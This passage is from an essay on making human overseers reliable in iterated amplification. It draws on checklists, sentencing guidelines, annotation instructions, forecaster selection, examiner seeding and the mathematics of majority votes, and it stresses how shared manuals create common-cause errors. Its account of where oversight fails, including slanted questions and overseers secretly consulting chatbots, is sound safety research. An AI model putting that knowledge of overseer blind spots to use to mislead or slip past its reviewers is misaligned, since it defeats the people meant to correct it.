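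Saunders also suggested a less ambitious manual that would cover only how to avoid incorrigible steps, leaving overseers to use their own judgement about how to do the job well. This version seems the most promising, because the team would have to describe only one class of dangerous steps, and most other errors would be ordinary mistakes that a user could notice and correct. But it requires the understanding of corrigibility that Christiano said he lacked, and he expected progress there to come from theory. Until then, the safest instruction for an overseer who suspects danger and finds no rule that covers it may be to stop and report it. If this happened at only 1% of the tree's 1,111 nodes, each original question would produce about 11 reports, and someone with good judgement would have to answer them.

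## Do written rules make people's judgements more reliable?

An instruction to stop and report is useful only if overseers follow it, and even a rule that everyone follows may be a bad one. Researchers have measured what changed when hospitals and courts gave experienced professionals written rules. Their results suggest what an overseer's manual could achieve and what it could get wrong.

### Surgical checklists

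The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes a 19-item checklist that operating teams use to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues (2009) recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. Complications fell from 11% of patients to 7%, and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use of the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks.

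Ontario then provided a test of surgical checklists under ordinary conditions. From July 2010, the province made hospitals report publicly how often they used one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared three months of surgery before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards, covering 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist, and three had significantly more.

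Checklists may well have had a modest benefit in Ontario, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. But the interval rules out an effect as large as the one Haynes and colleagues saw, where deaths fell by almost half.

One explanation is that the Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. The hospitals reported their own compliance, and the figure was never below 98% after June 2010. Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial on the study, which The Hospitalist covered under the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff completed a mandatory checklist in full for only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% for patients whose checklist was complete, and did not fall for the others. This difference may be due more to the patients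 than to the checklist, since a team rushing to save someone's life has less time for a form. Urbach and colleagues think such selection probably explains much of the poor result among patients with incomplete checklists.

Training may also matter. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a longer set of checklists that covered the patient's whole stay. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals reported using an educational programme or some other special measure to introduce the checklist.

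*The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, includes better results from Scotland, where a nationwide study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) found that surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. But Scottish hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the checklist.

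The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. Hospital staff knew that researchers were watching, which can make people more careful, and there was no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. When thousands of hospitals adopt checklists, some will improve by chance, and those are more likely to publish their results than hospitals that saw no improvement. When Urbach and colleagues wrote, no randomized trial had shown that a surgical checklist works.

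A short list of reminders therefore seems to help somewhat at best, unless its users take it seriously. A team developing an overseer's manual would have one advantage over Ontario's health ministry, because overseers work in writing and the team could check whether they had asked the required questions. But an overseer could type "I have checked that the user can see this plan" without having checked, just as a nurse can tick a box without doing the task.

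### Sentencing guidelines

Sentencing guidelines are a closer match than surgical checklists for a manual that shows overseers how to divide a question. The guidelines set, or at least narrow down, the sentence a judge should give, whereas a checklist reminds surgeons of things they already accept as right.

In the early 1970s, researchers asked 50 American federal judges to sentence the same set of offenders from identical files. For one offender, the most lenient judge chose three years in prison, and the most severe chose 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Such results helped persuade Congress to pass the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, and binding guidelines followed in November 1987. A judge now scored the seriousness of the crime and the offender's criminal record, then looked up the two scores in a table of 258 boxes. Each box gave a range of sentences, with the top only 25% above the bottom.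 Judges could go outside the range only in limited circumstances.

Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, measured the effect of the guidelines by comparing judges in federal courts that assign cases at random. Over many cases, judges in the same courthouse should receive much the same mix of offenders, so a lasting difference in their average sentences must come from the judges. The expected difference between two judges fell from 17% of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. Measured in months, it fell proportionally less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences became longer.

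The guidelines may not explain the whole change. Congress had also introduced mandatory minimum sentences for many drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. The guidelines applied only to crimes committed after they took effect, and legal challenges delayed their use, so judges decided about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 without them.

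Comparing averages also misses some kinds of disagreement. If one judge is harsh on fraud and lenient on drug dealing, and another is the opposite, their average sentences may be the same even though they disagree about almost every offender. Giving both judges the same files would reveal this, but courts can't have two judges each sentence the same person.

In 2005, the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, so judges still had to consult them but no longer had to follow them. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, studied about 270,000 cases from courthouses that passed a statistical test for random assignment of cases to judges. She estimated how much longer a sentence, in months, a defendant could expect from a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse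 average, meaning harsher than about five in six colleagues.

| Period | Status of the guidelines | Extra months, all prison sentences | Extra months, excluding cases with mandatory minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | Binding | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| May 2003 to January 2005 | Binding, with stricter review on appeal | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| January 2005 to November 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 |
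| December 2007 to September 2009 | Advisory, with weaker review on appeal | 5.3 | 3.3 |

Yang concludes that the differences between judges doubled after the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. But they doubled between the first period and the last, and about half of the increase had happened by the second period, when the guidelines were still binding. In cases without mandatory minimums, judges differed about as much at the end as they had just before the decision. The figures are therefore consistent with looser rules making judges differ more, but they are weaker evidence for it than Yang's conclusion suggests.

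Prosecutors probably explain part of the pattern. In the published version of her article, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Yang reports that prosecutors appear to decide whether to bring a charge with a mandatory minimum partly based on which judge has the case. She also finds that judges appointed after 2005 followed the guidelines less closely than judges who had worked under them when they were binding. Habits formed under a strict rule may therefore outlast the rule for a while. Consistent with this, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) found that the spread between judges in the same city widened in 25 of 30 large cities over the 13 years after the decision, although the trend slowed after 2011.

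Anderson and colleagues warn that strict rules for judges, who decide last, give more power to everyone who acts earlier, including prosecutors. For example, an undercover agent who chooses to buy a larger quantity of drugs from a suspect largely determines the sentence, because the sentencing guidelines convert quantity into prison time. Before the guidelines, a judge who thought the agent had inflated the amount could impose a shorter sentence.

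The same could happen in a tree of overseers. If a manual prescribes how to answer a question once it has been worded, whoever words it has more control over the outcome. An overseer higher up could ask a slanted question, perhaps without noticing, and the overseers below would all give the prescribed answer. Their consistency would make the slant harder to spot. A rule that allows overseers to object to the question would restore some of the discretion that the manual takes away.

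### Agreement and accuracy

Anderson and colleagues say they did not measure whether sentences were just. They use "disparity" only for differences that depend on which judge decides the case, so disparity would be zero if every judge applied a bad law identically. For example, federal law punished crack cocaine more severely than the same weight of powdered cocaine. Many people thought this unjust, but it was not disparity by this definition, because a defendant would face the same difference before any judge.

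Critics of the guidelines complained of this kind of uniformity. Law360 quoted one as saying that the later rise in disparity came mostly from judges trying to be more lenient than "indisputably overly severe guidelines". If that is right, sentences became more just as they became less consistent, and a researcher who looked only at consistency would have recorded the change as a decline.

A standard formula in statistics shows how the two can come apart. Suppose that several people estimate a quantity with a true value. Their mean squared error, which is the average of the squares of their individual errors, has two parts:

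mean squared error = bias² + variance.

The bias is the distance between their average estimate and the truth, and the variance measures how widely they scatter around their own average.

Suppose the right sentence for some crime is 24 months. Without guidelines, judges choose 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of 6 months, so their mean squared error is 0² + 6² = 36. A guideline then reduces the standard deviation to 2 months but moves the average to 34. The judges now agree much more, but their mean squared error is 10² + 2² = 104, almost three times as large. If the guideline had moved the average only to 26 months, the error would have been 2² + 2² = 8. With the same reduction in spread, the guideline lowers the error as long as it shifts the average by less than about 5.7 months. So a slightly wrong rule can still make judgements more accurate when they would otherwise vary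 widely, but the less they vary without the rule, the more accurate the rule has to be.

This calculation requires knowing the right answer. Surgeons have something close to it, because everyone agrees that fewer patients should die, so the Ontario study's result could count against checklists. There is no agreed list of correct criminal sentences, so researchers measured how much judges differ, which doesn't require such a list. A team testing an overseer's manual on questions about fairness or harm would also lack agreed answers. Agreement between overseers would be the easiest thing to measure, and the team might come to treat it as the goal.

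### Instructions for people who label data

AI developers face this problem whenever they hire people to label training examples, for instance by marking which comments are hateful. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen, Hovy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which ask every labeller to apply one view, from descriptive instructions, which invite labellers to give their own. In an experiment with social media posts, labellers given detailed prescriptive rules about hate speech agreed with each other far more often than labellers asked for their own opinion.

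Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developers want to know. Under prescriptive instructions, a disagreement means somebody has made a mistake or a rule is unclear, and the developers can fix either. Under descriptive instructions, it may mean people hold different views about what is hateful, which the developers might well want to know. If developers ask "Is this comment hateful?" without saying whose view counts, they can't tell afterwards whether a disagreement was a mistake or a difference of opinion.

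An overseer's manual would probably need both kinds of instruction, those that enforce one standard and those that allow disagreement. The team wants every overseer to apply the same strict standard when judging whether a plan hides something from the user. But thoughtful people differ on whether a transit design treats night-shift workers fairly, and a rule that made all overseers give the same answer would hide the difference from whoever has to choose the design. The manual could tell overseers to report such disagreements instead of settling them.

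Instructions can also influence people in unintended ways. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra, Geva and colleagues (2023) studied 14 datasets for testing how well AI systems understand language. Hired workers had written the test questions after reading instructions with a few examples. The workers broke no rules, but they learned from the examples what a good question was supposed to look like and tended to copy their patterns. As a result, the datasets contained too many questions of the same few types. Models handled these types better than questions that did not follow the examples, so they seemed more capable than they were.

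Worked examples are the natural way for an overseer's manual to explain a dangerous split, but they may narrow what overseers look for. If most of the examples involve a plan that hides spending from a user, overseers may become very good at noticing hidden spending and less alert to a plan that tells the user everything but can't be stopped once it starts. A test by the manual's writers might not reveal the gap, since it would probably contain the same kinds of danger. People who have never seen the manual could write the test questions instead.

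More recent work on judging AI systems is more prescriptive. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 doctors helped to write separate scoring criteria for each of 5,000 conversations about health, and an AI model checks which criteria an answer meets. This removes most of the scatter between human raters, because the same model applies the same criteria every time. But if a doctor forgot to list an important warning, an answer that includes it gets no credit for it, and repeating the test doesn't correct the error. Such an omission affects only the conversation the criteria were written for, whereas an omission from a general rule in a manual would affect every question of that kind.

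### How rules turn scattered mistakes into shared ones

In each of these cases, written rules replace part of each person's judgement with that of whoever wrote the rules. People then differ less because they no longer rely on their own habits and guesses. If the rule-writers knew better than the people following the rules, the answers also improve. But where the rule-writers were wrong, everyone makes the same mistake, as the bookkeepers did when their handbook gave last year's tax rate.

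Suppose that two overseers without a manual separately answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each gets about 10% of them, or 100, wrong. Their mistakes are independent, so they both get the same question wrong only about 10 times. Comparing their answers therefore exposes about 90 of each overseer's 100 mistakes.

If both overseers are now given a manual that cuts these private mistakes to 2% but contains one bad rule, which produces the wrong answer to 30 of the questions, each makes about 49 mistakes, half as many as before. But they agree on the wrong answer to about 30 questions, three times as many as before, and comparing their answers exposes almost none of the mistakes caused by the bad rule. Adding more overseers with the same manual would not help, because these mistakes are common-cause errors, which affect all the overseers at once.

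So the manual is clearly an improvement if each question goes to a single overseer and nobody checks the answer, but it can leave developers worse off if they rely on comparing overseers to catch mistakes. The harm could be greater if they train a model to seek high scores, since the model may learn to exploit the mistake the overseers share.

Shared mistakes are at least easier to fix than unrelated ones. Once someone finds the bad rule, correcting it prevents all 30 wrong answers, whereas 100 unrelated mistakes may have 100 different causes. As with the bookkeepers' handbook, finding the bad rule takes someone who hasn't read the manual. In this example, such an overseer would disagree with a trained colleague on about 27 of the 30 affected questions. They would also disagree on about 113 others, mostly because of the untrained overseer's own mistakes, so the team would have to look into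 about 140 disagreements to find those 27. The team wouldn't need to do this for every question, because a regular sample would be enough to reveal that certain disagreements kept involving the same rule.

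## Can good overseers be selected and trained?

In that example, the overseer who hadn't read the manual made many more mistakes than the trained colleague. People also differ in how well they judge before any training, so a team could look for the best judges. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell call such people "superjudges". They hope researchers could find, train or assemble judges good enough to make debate between AI systems trustworthy. That depends on whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, whether good judgment carries over from one subject to another, and whether people can learn it.

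The word "superjudges" comes from "superforecasters", people who are unusually good at predicting world events. Forecasting is easier to study than overseeing, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened.

### Training forecasters

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held tournaments in which five university teams predicted world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and tested ways to improve their forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years.

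The tournaments measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability forecast for each possible outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

In the first year, Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned people to no training or to one of two courses that took about 45 minutes. The more effective course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and other biases. Among people who worked alone, forecasts made midway through the time a question was open had an average score of 0.40 without training and 0.36 with this course, where lower is better. Over all four years, the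 course improved the scores of people working alone by 6% to 12%. That is a good result for less than an hour of teaching, although everyone in the first two years had at least a bachelor's degree, and a less educated group might gain more or less.

The benefit also lasted. Trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each tournament, which ran for eight or nine months, and Irving and Askell cite improvements one to two years after training. But the forecasters could reopen the course material at any time, so some of the lasting benefit may come from rereading it.

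Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, found that the course mostly reduced random errors, even though it warned people about biases, which are systematic. They divide the causes of inaccurate forecasts into three and illustrate them with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which is 25%.

- **Bias:** a forecaster who believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, and is too high on average however many rounds they play.
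- **Information:** a forecaster who has seen the first toss says 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. These forecasts vary, but they vary with the result.
- **Noise:** a forecaster who has seen the toss of an unrelated coin, and mistakes it for the first toss, also says 50% or 0%, but the variation has nothing to do with the result.

Satopää and colleagues then estimated how much each cause contributed to the improvement in Brier scores, using forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known.

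| Comparison | From less bias | From more information | From less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained and untrained teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Superforecasters and ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Training had almost no effect on bias. Trained and untrained people overestimated, by nearly the same amount, the chance that the status quo would change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the training mainly helped people turn vague hunches into numbers. For example, people who know that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 90% only 9 to 1, will use the two figures more consistently.

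Their model gives each group a single figure for bias, so one forecaster's quirk would probably count as noise. This fits the distinction between systematic and random errors, because a second forecaster would not share the quirk. It also makes the result less encouraging for a team that plans to put several overseers on each question, since voting would remove much of the same error as the course. A course like this would help most where only one overseer answers each question. In the tournaments, only putting people in teams clearly reduced bias, and those teams had received extra instruction in challenging each other.

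### Selecting forecasters

After the first year, the Good Judgment Project put its 60 best forecasters, roughly the top 2%, in five teams of 12. These superforecasters' forecasts midway through a question scored 0.19 (lower is better), compared with 0.28 for trained members of ordinary teams and 0.39 for untrained people working alone. According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, there was no sign of regression to the mean for two years in a row. If the superforecasters had merely been lucky in the first year, they would have fallen back towards the average.

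This shows that forecasting takes skill, but not how much of the superforecasters' lead came from selection. The project did not randomly assign some of the top forecasters to continue alone or in ordinary teams. The superforecasters gained able colleagues and a flattering title at the same time, and either could have made them work harder. The table's last row therefore combines the effect of selecting good forecasters with the effect of how the project then treated them.

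Luck would matter much more if a team selected overseers with a short test. Suppose 100 candidates each answer 50 questions, and all of them have a true error rate of 10%. About three will make no more than one mistake. The team might hire those three believing they are wrong at most 2% of the time, when they would still be wrong 10% of the time. Retesting the best candidates on new questions would reveal this, as the second year of the tournament would have revealed which forecasters had been lucky.

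Longer tests help, but they take a lot of time. A test that requires 300 correct answers in a row would take each candidate 75 hours. It would exclude 95% of people with a true error rate of 1%, but also a quarter of those with a rate of 0.1%.

Traits are easier to select for than performance on the work, but they are weak guides to how well any one person will do. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), the better forecasters were more intelligent, knew more about politics, and were more willing to look for evidence against their own views. However, *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports a correlation of only 0.23 between forecasters' accuracy and their scores on an intelligence test, so intelligence accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The best single behavioural predictor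 was how often people updated their forecasts, which one can observe only by giving them the work. The equivalent for overseers might be how readily they revise an answer when an assistant points out a problem. This would be worth measuring anyway, because the safety argument depends on overseers accepting correction.

Even moderate gains could matter a lot in a tree of overseers. The superforecasters' Brier scores were about half those of untrained people working alone. A Brier score is not an error rate, but suppose that selection and training also halved an overseer's rate of fatal errors, from 1% to 0.5%. If every error ruined the result, the tree of 1,111 nodes would still fail more than 99% of the time. But if better overseers also caught more bad subanswers, so that only 10% of bad subanswers did damage instead of 20%, the tree's failure rate would fall from 14% to about 2%. A selection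 test should therefore include finding other people's mistakes.

### Keeping examiners to a standard

Unlike forecasters, people who mark history essays never find out whether they were right. Examination boards still need an essay to get roughly the same mark from any of their thousands of markers, and their methods are probably the closest large-scale practice to what a team of overseers would need.

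In England, senior examiners first agree on marks for a set of sample answers. Markers study some of these with explanations, practise on others, and start work only when their marks on a further set are close enough to the agreed ones. The marking software then mixes "seeds", answers that senior examiners have already marked, into their work. Markers can't tell seeds from ordinary answers. A marker whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones may have to stop, and someone else may have to re-mark the affected answers.

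Employers use a related method, frame-of-reference training, for managers who appraise staff. The managers rate examples of good and bad performance, compare their ratings with those of experts, and discuss the differences until they agree on what each rating means.

Seeds can slowly reveal drift, the gradual change in a marker's standard through tiredness or habit, which a test at the start cannot detect. Suppose that one answer in 20 is a seed, and that a marker's rate of serious errors has risen from 5% to 15%. If the board stops anyone who gets at least three of 20 seeds wrong, it has about a 60% chance of stopping this marker after 400 answers. It will also stop about 8% of the markers who haven't changed. An overseer who takes 15 minutes a question would need 100 hours to answer that many. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would be almost impossible to detect this way. Seeds are therefore a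 good way to catch overseers who have become careless, but they can't show that an individual is as reliable as a deep tree might require.

The agreed mark is also only the senior examiners' opinion. If they undervalue an unusual but excellent kind of essay, markers will learn to do the same from the practice answers, and those who mark such essays higher will fail the seeds. An overseer team would have this problem with any seed about fairness or harm. It could let overseers challenge a seed and have someone outside the team decide, so that some answers counted as mistakes would instead be treated as signs that the standard may be wrong.

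### Screening people who label data

AI developers have relied on cruder methods. On Mechanical Turk, where Saunders's imaginary Bob works, customers commonly filter workers by their record. For *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) recruited people to judge computer-written summaries of documents, accepting only workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with at least 99% approved by customers. Despite their records, 62 of the 200 who took part failed a simple attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

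Zhang and colleagues added two steps of their own. In the first, workers studied definitions and examples, then judged three summaries on six points, such as whether everything in the summary also appeared in the document. Only 26 of the 200 workers made no more than one mistake. Those 26 could take the second step, an endurance task of about an hour with ten documents and four summaries of each, and 12 finished it. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of those 12 workers.

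The 12 workers agreed with each other fairly well. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the best-matched pair reached 0.55. Three researchers who did the same task reached only 0.27. This comparison is biased towards the workers, because they formed 66 pairs that could produce a high figure and the researchers formed only three. When Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' judgements with experts' on part of the data, the match was worse than they had hoped, and they concluded that the workers still needed "further training in correctness".

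Their endurance task explains part of this, since workers passed it by finishing. It selected for stamina, which an overseer needs, but didn't check whether the later answers were right. To get correct answers, a team has to test for accuracy throughout.

One of the 12 workers agreed with the others much less than the rest did. The software's records showed that this worker had usually submitted ratings in less time than most people need to read the document. Removing the worker raised the group's agreement, as removing any outlier would, but the timing gave Zhang and colleagues a reason other than disagreement. Without such evidence, a team that dismisses outliers may dismiss the one overseer who has noticed a mistake the others share.

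Workers who want to save time can now give the questions to a chatbot. This defeats much of the screening, because a good chatbot will pass attention checks, answer many seeds correctly and agree with other workers who use it. Workers can also get past a timing check by waiting before they submit. Secret chatbot use is worse for iterated amplification than ordinary carelessness. Overseers are supposed to use AI assistants, but only the ones the developers have trained and examined. If an overseer secretly consults another model, that model's judgement enters the training data as if it were a person's, and overseers who consult the same model will share its errors. A team could have overseers work on computers it controls and ask them to explain a sample of their answers in conversation, but both measures would cost far more than $43 a person.

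Another way to find reliable people is to recruit them by profession, as OpenAI did with the doctors who worked on HealthBench. A medical degree shows that someone knows medicine, but an overseer also has to be good at judging arguments, and Irving and Askell warn that this may be quite different from knowing a subject.

The UK's AI Security Institute still treats the reliability of human raters as an open problem. Its research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists fixed expectations, limited attention and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error in the human judgements used to train AI. One of its proposals is a gentler form of selection, in which developers keep all the raters but give less weight to those whose confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. This would make use of people who are often wrong but know when they are guessing. Developers would still need questions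 with known answers to identify them.

### Does the skill carry over to questions without answers?

All these methods select people on questions that somebody can already answer or will soon be able to answer, but iterated amplification needs overseers for questions that nobody will be able to answer soon. Irving and Askell say that if judging ability doesn't carry over from one field to another, we can have little confidence that it carries over to the new arguments a very capable AI might produce.

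Within forecasting, skill does seem to carry over between subjects. The tournament questions ranged from Ebola epidemics to the gap between German and Spanish bond yields, and nobody could have been an expert on all of them. It is less clear how superforecasters compare with experts. Mellers and colleagues repeat a well-known claim that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by about 30%. A review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, calls this a misconception, because the figure came from the project's best method of combining forecasts. The reviewers found surprisingly few studies comparing generalists with experts, and in the best of them, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well.

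In a 2017 study, Mellers and colleagues tested whether superforecasters were also better at other kinds of judgement. They gave two surveys, six months apart, to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. One question asked how likely a woman is to have a disease if she tests positive for it. The disease affects 1% of the women screened, and the test detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%, because there are so many more healthy women that they account for most of the positive results. Forty percent of the superforecasters got this right, compared with 18% of the ordinary forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates.

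Superforecasters did best, or tied for best, on every task. But most of them failed the disease question, and their wrong answers were about as far off as everyone else's. The ordinary forecasters in this study had also worked alone and received no training in probability, so the superforecasters' advantage may partly reflect what they learned in the project. The tasks all involved probability or the use of evidence, which forecasters practise constantly. None required judging whether a plan was fair, or whether it hid something from the person it was meant to help.

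The same study discusses two qualities that researchers can measure when nobody knows the right answer. A good judge should at least be consistent, giving similar answers to similar cases, and discriminating, giving different answers to different ones. Mellers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 27 general practitioners estimated the probability of heart failure for a series of patients, five of whom appeared twice. In 13% of the repeated cases, a doctor's two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points. At least one of the two must have been quite inaccurate, and researchers can tell this without knowing anything about the patient.

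Across the two surveys, people who did well on one of these standards tended to do slightly better on the others, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.39 and an average of 0.20. Consistency is therefore useful for rejecting bad candidates but a poor way to identify superjudges, since a judge can be perfectly consistent while always undervaluing night-shift workers.

Irving and Askell mention an experiment that suggests a test for this kind of error. Researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés and randomly varied whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. The name affected how many replies they got. It should have made no difference, so the experiment revealed a bias without anyone having to know which applicants deserved the job. A team could test overseers in the same way, with two versions of a question that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter.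 In a question about only the engineering costs of the transit designs, for example, it might swap which neighbourhood is rich and which is poor. The test can expose a bias that all the candidates share, which comparing them with each other cannot. But the team has to suspect the bias before it can choose which detail to change.

Forecasting offers another partial solution. A team could ask candidates how a transit line will perform in its first year, then score their forecasts when the year ends. Nobody knows the answer at the time of the test, so candidates can't look it up and no examiner can leak it. Forecasting would not test candidates on questions about what people should value, because no later event will settle them.

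None of this selects for honesty, the quality that the base case needs most. The tournaments rewarded forecasters for being right, so a forecaster who hoped to deceive the organizers about something else could have scored just as well. A team could test for honesty by creating situations in which an overseer gains by hiding a mistake. But people who mean to cheat will behave well if they suspect a test, at least until it is over.

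## When does adding overseers reduce error?

A selection test will pass some people who make occasional mistakes, and perhaps a few who mean to cheat. Developers can limit the damage by giving each question to several overseers and using the majority answer. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the overseers get the same questions wrong.

### Majority votes

Suppose three overseers separately answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is wrong with probability ε. The majority is wrong if two of them are wrong or if all three are. There are three possible pairs, and the chance that a given pair is wrong while the third overseer is right is ε²(1 − ε). The chance that all three are wrong is ε³. So the majority is wrong with probability

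3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

If three overseers are each independently wrong on 1% of questions, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 questions. With five overseers, at least three have to be wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 questions.

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is a general result about majority votes between two answers, one of which is correct (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). If all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, a larger (odd) group is more likely to be right, and its chance approaches 100% as it grows. If each voter is more often wrong than right, the majority is wrong even more often than a single voter. For example, three overseers who are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority 65% of the time.

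In the tree of 1,111 nodes, a single overseer with a 1% error rate at each node almost always spoiled the final answer if any error was fatal. Using three independent voters at each node triples the work but cuts the chance of a spoiled answer to 1 − (1 − 0.000298)^1,111, or about 28%. Using five cuts it to about 1%.

### Votes that can themselves go wrong

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, used majority votes to design reliable machines out of unreliable parts. These lectures, which he published in 1956, treat a problem that Condorcet's theorem leaves out, because the part that takes the vote can also fail. It receives three signals and should pass on whichever value at least two of them carry, but with probability ε it does the opposite. If each incoming signal is wrong with probability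 η, independently of the others, the outgoing signal is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The result can't be more reliable than the last part, however good the incoming signals are. If the parts fail less than one time in six, repeated voting can still hold the error rate steady a little above the parts' own failure rate. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give an error rate of about 10%. If they fail more often than one time in six, errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss.

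A computer can count yes-or-no votes almost perfectly. But if three overseers each write a transit plan, someone has to decide which plans agree and which to adopt. If that person, like each overseer, is wrong 1% of the time, the group's answer is wrong about 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single overseer's. To reduce the error, several people would have to share this final decision too.

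Voting can also require an impractical number of parts in long calculations. One of von Neumann's designs tripled the machinery at every step, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need 3^160 times as many parts, which he noted was more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe. Another of his designs needed fewer parts. It carried each signal on a bundle of lines and repeatedly brought the lines back toward the majority value. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors. A quarter more copies would make it about 1,600 times as reliable.

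If the three overseers at each node of a tree share one set of ten subquestions, the tree needs 3,333 answers. If each overseer instead writes ten subquestions and gets separate answers to them, it needs 83,793. Sharing subquestions is probably the practical choice, but whoever writes them can mislead all three overseers at once.

Both designs need errors to be independent. Von Neumann assumed that each part failed with the same fixed probability, whatever the time, its inputs or its history, but he called this assumption unrealistic. People fit it even less well, since they get tired, read the same manual and talk to each other.

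### Errors that strike every overseer at once

An example from nuclear plants shows how much a shared cause of error can matter. Swain and Guttmann describe a technician who has to calibrate three safety instruments. If he had an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, he would get all three wrong one time in a million. But he uses the same test equipment for all three, and he sets it up wrongly about 1% of the time. They judged that in nine out of ten such cases he would become suspicious when the second instrument also seemed to need adjusting. He would still get all three wrong one time in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often as if the errors were independent.

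Overseers who never meet can still share a cause of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer that votes are statistically independent because no voter influenced another. Secret ballots prevent direct influence, but voters may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or worked in the same hot room. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that something misled the others too. For overseers, the shared causes would include the wording of the question, the manual and the training course. Assistants are an extreme case, because three identical copies of a model that always responds to an input in the same way would all cast the same vote.

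Suppose that each overseer still errs 1% of the time, but that a tenth of the errors are common-cause errors. At any node, every overseer is then wrong together 0.1% of the time, and each has a 0.9% chance of making a private error, independently of the others. With three voters, private errors make the majority wrong with probability 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³, or about 0.024%. Adding the common-cause errors gives about 0.124% per node, so the tree fails 1 − (1 − 0.00124)^1,111 of the time, or about 75%. With a very large number of voters, private errors almost never change the result, but the tree still fails 1 − 0.999^1,111 of the time, or about 67%.

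| Overseers at each node | Tree fails if all errors are independent | Tree fails if a tenth of errors are common-cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 3 | 28% | 75% |
| 5 | 1% | 67% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 67% |

The failure rate would fall to 10% only if common causes accounted for less than about 1% of each overseer's errors. It would be very hard to show this for people who had all studied the same manual.

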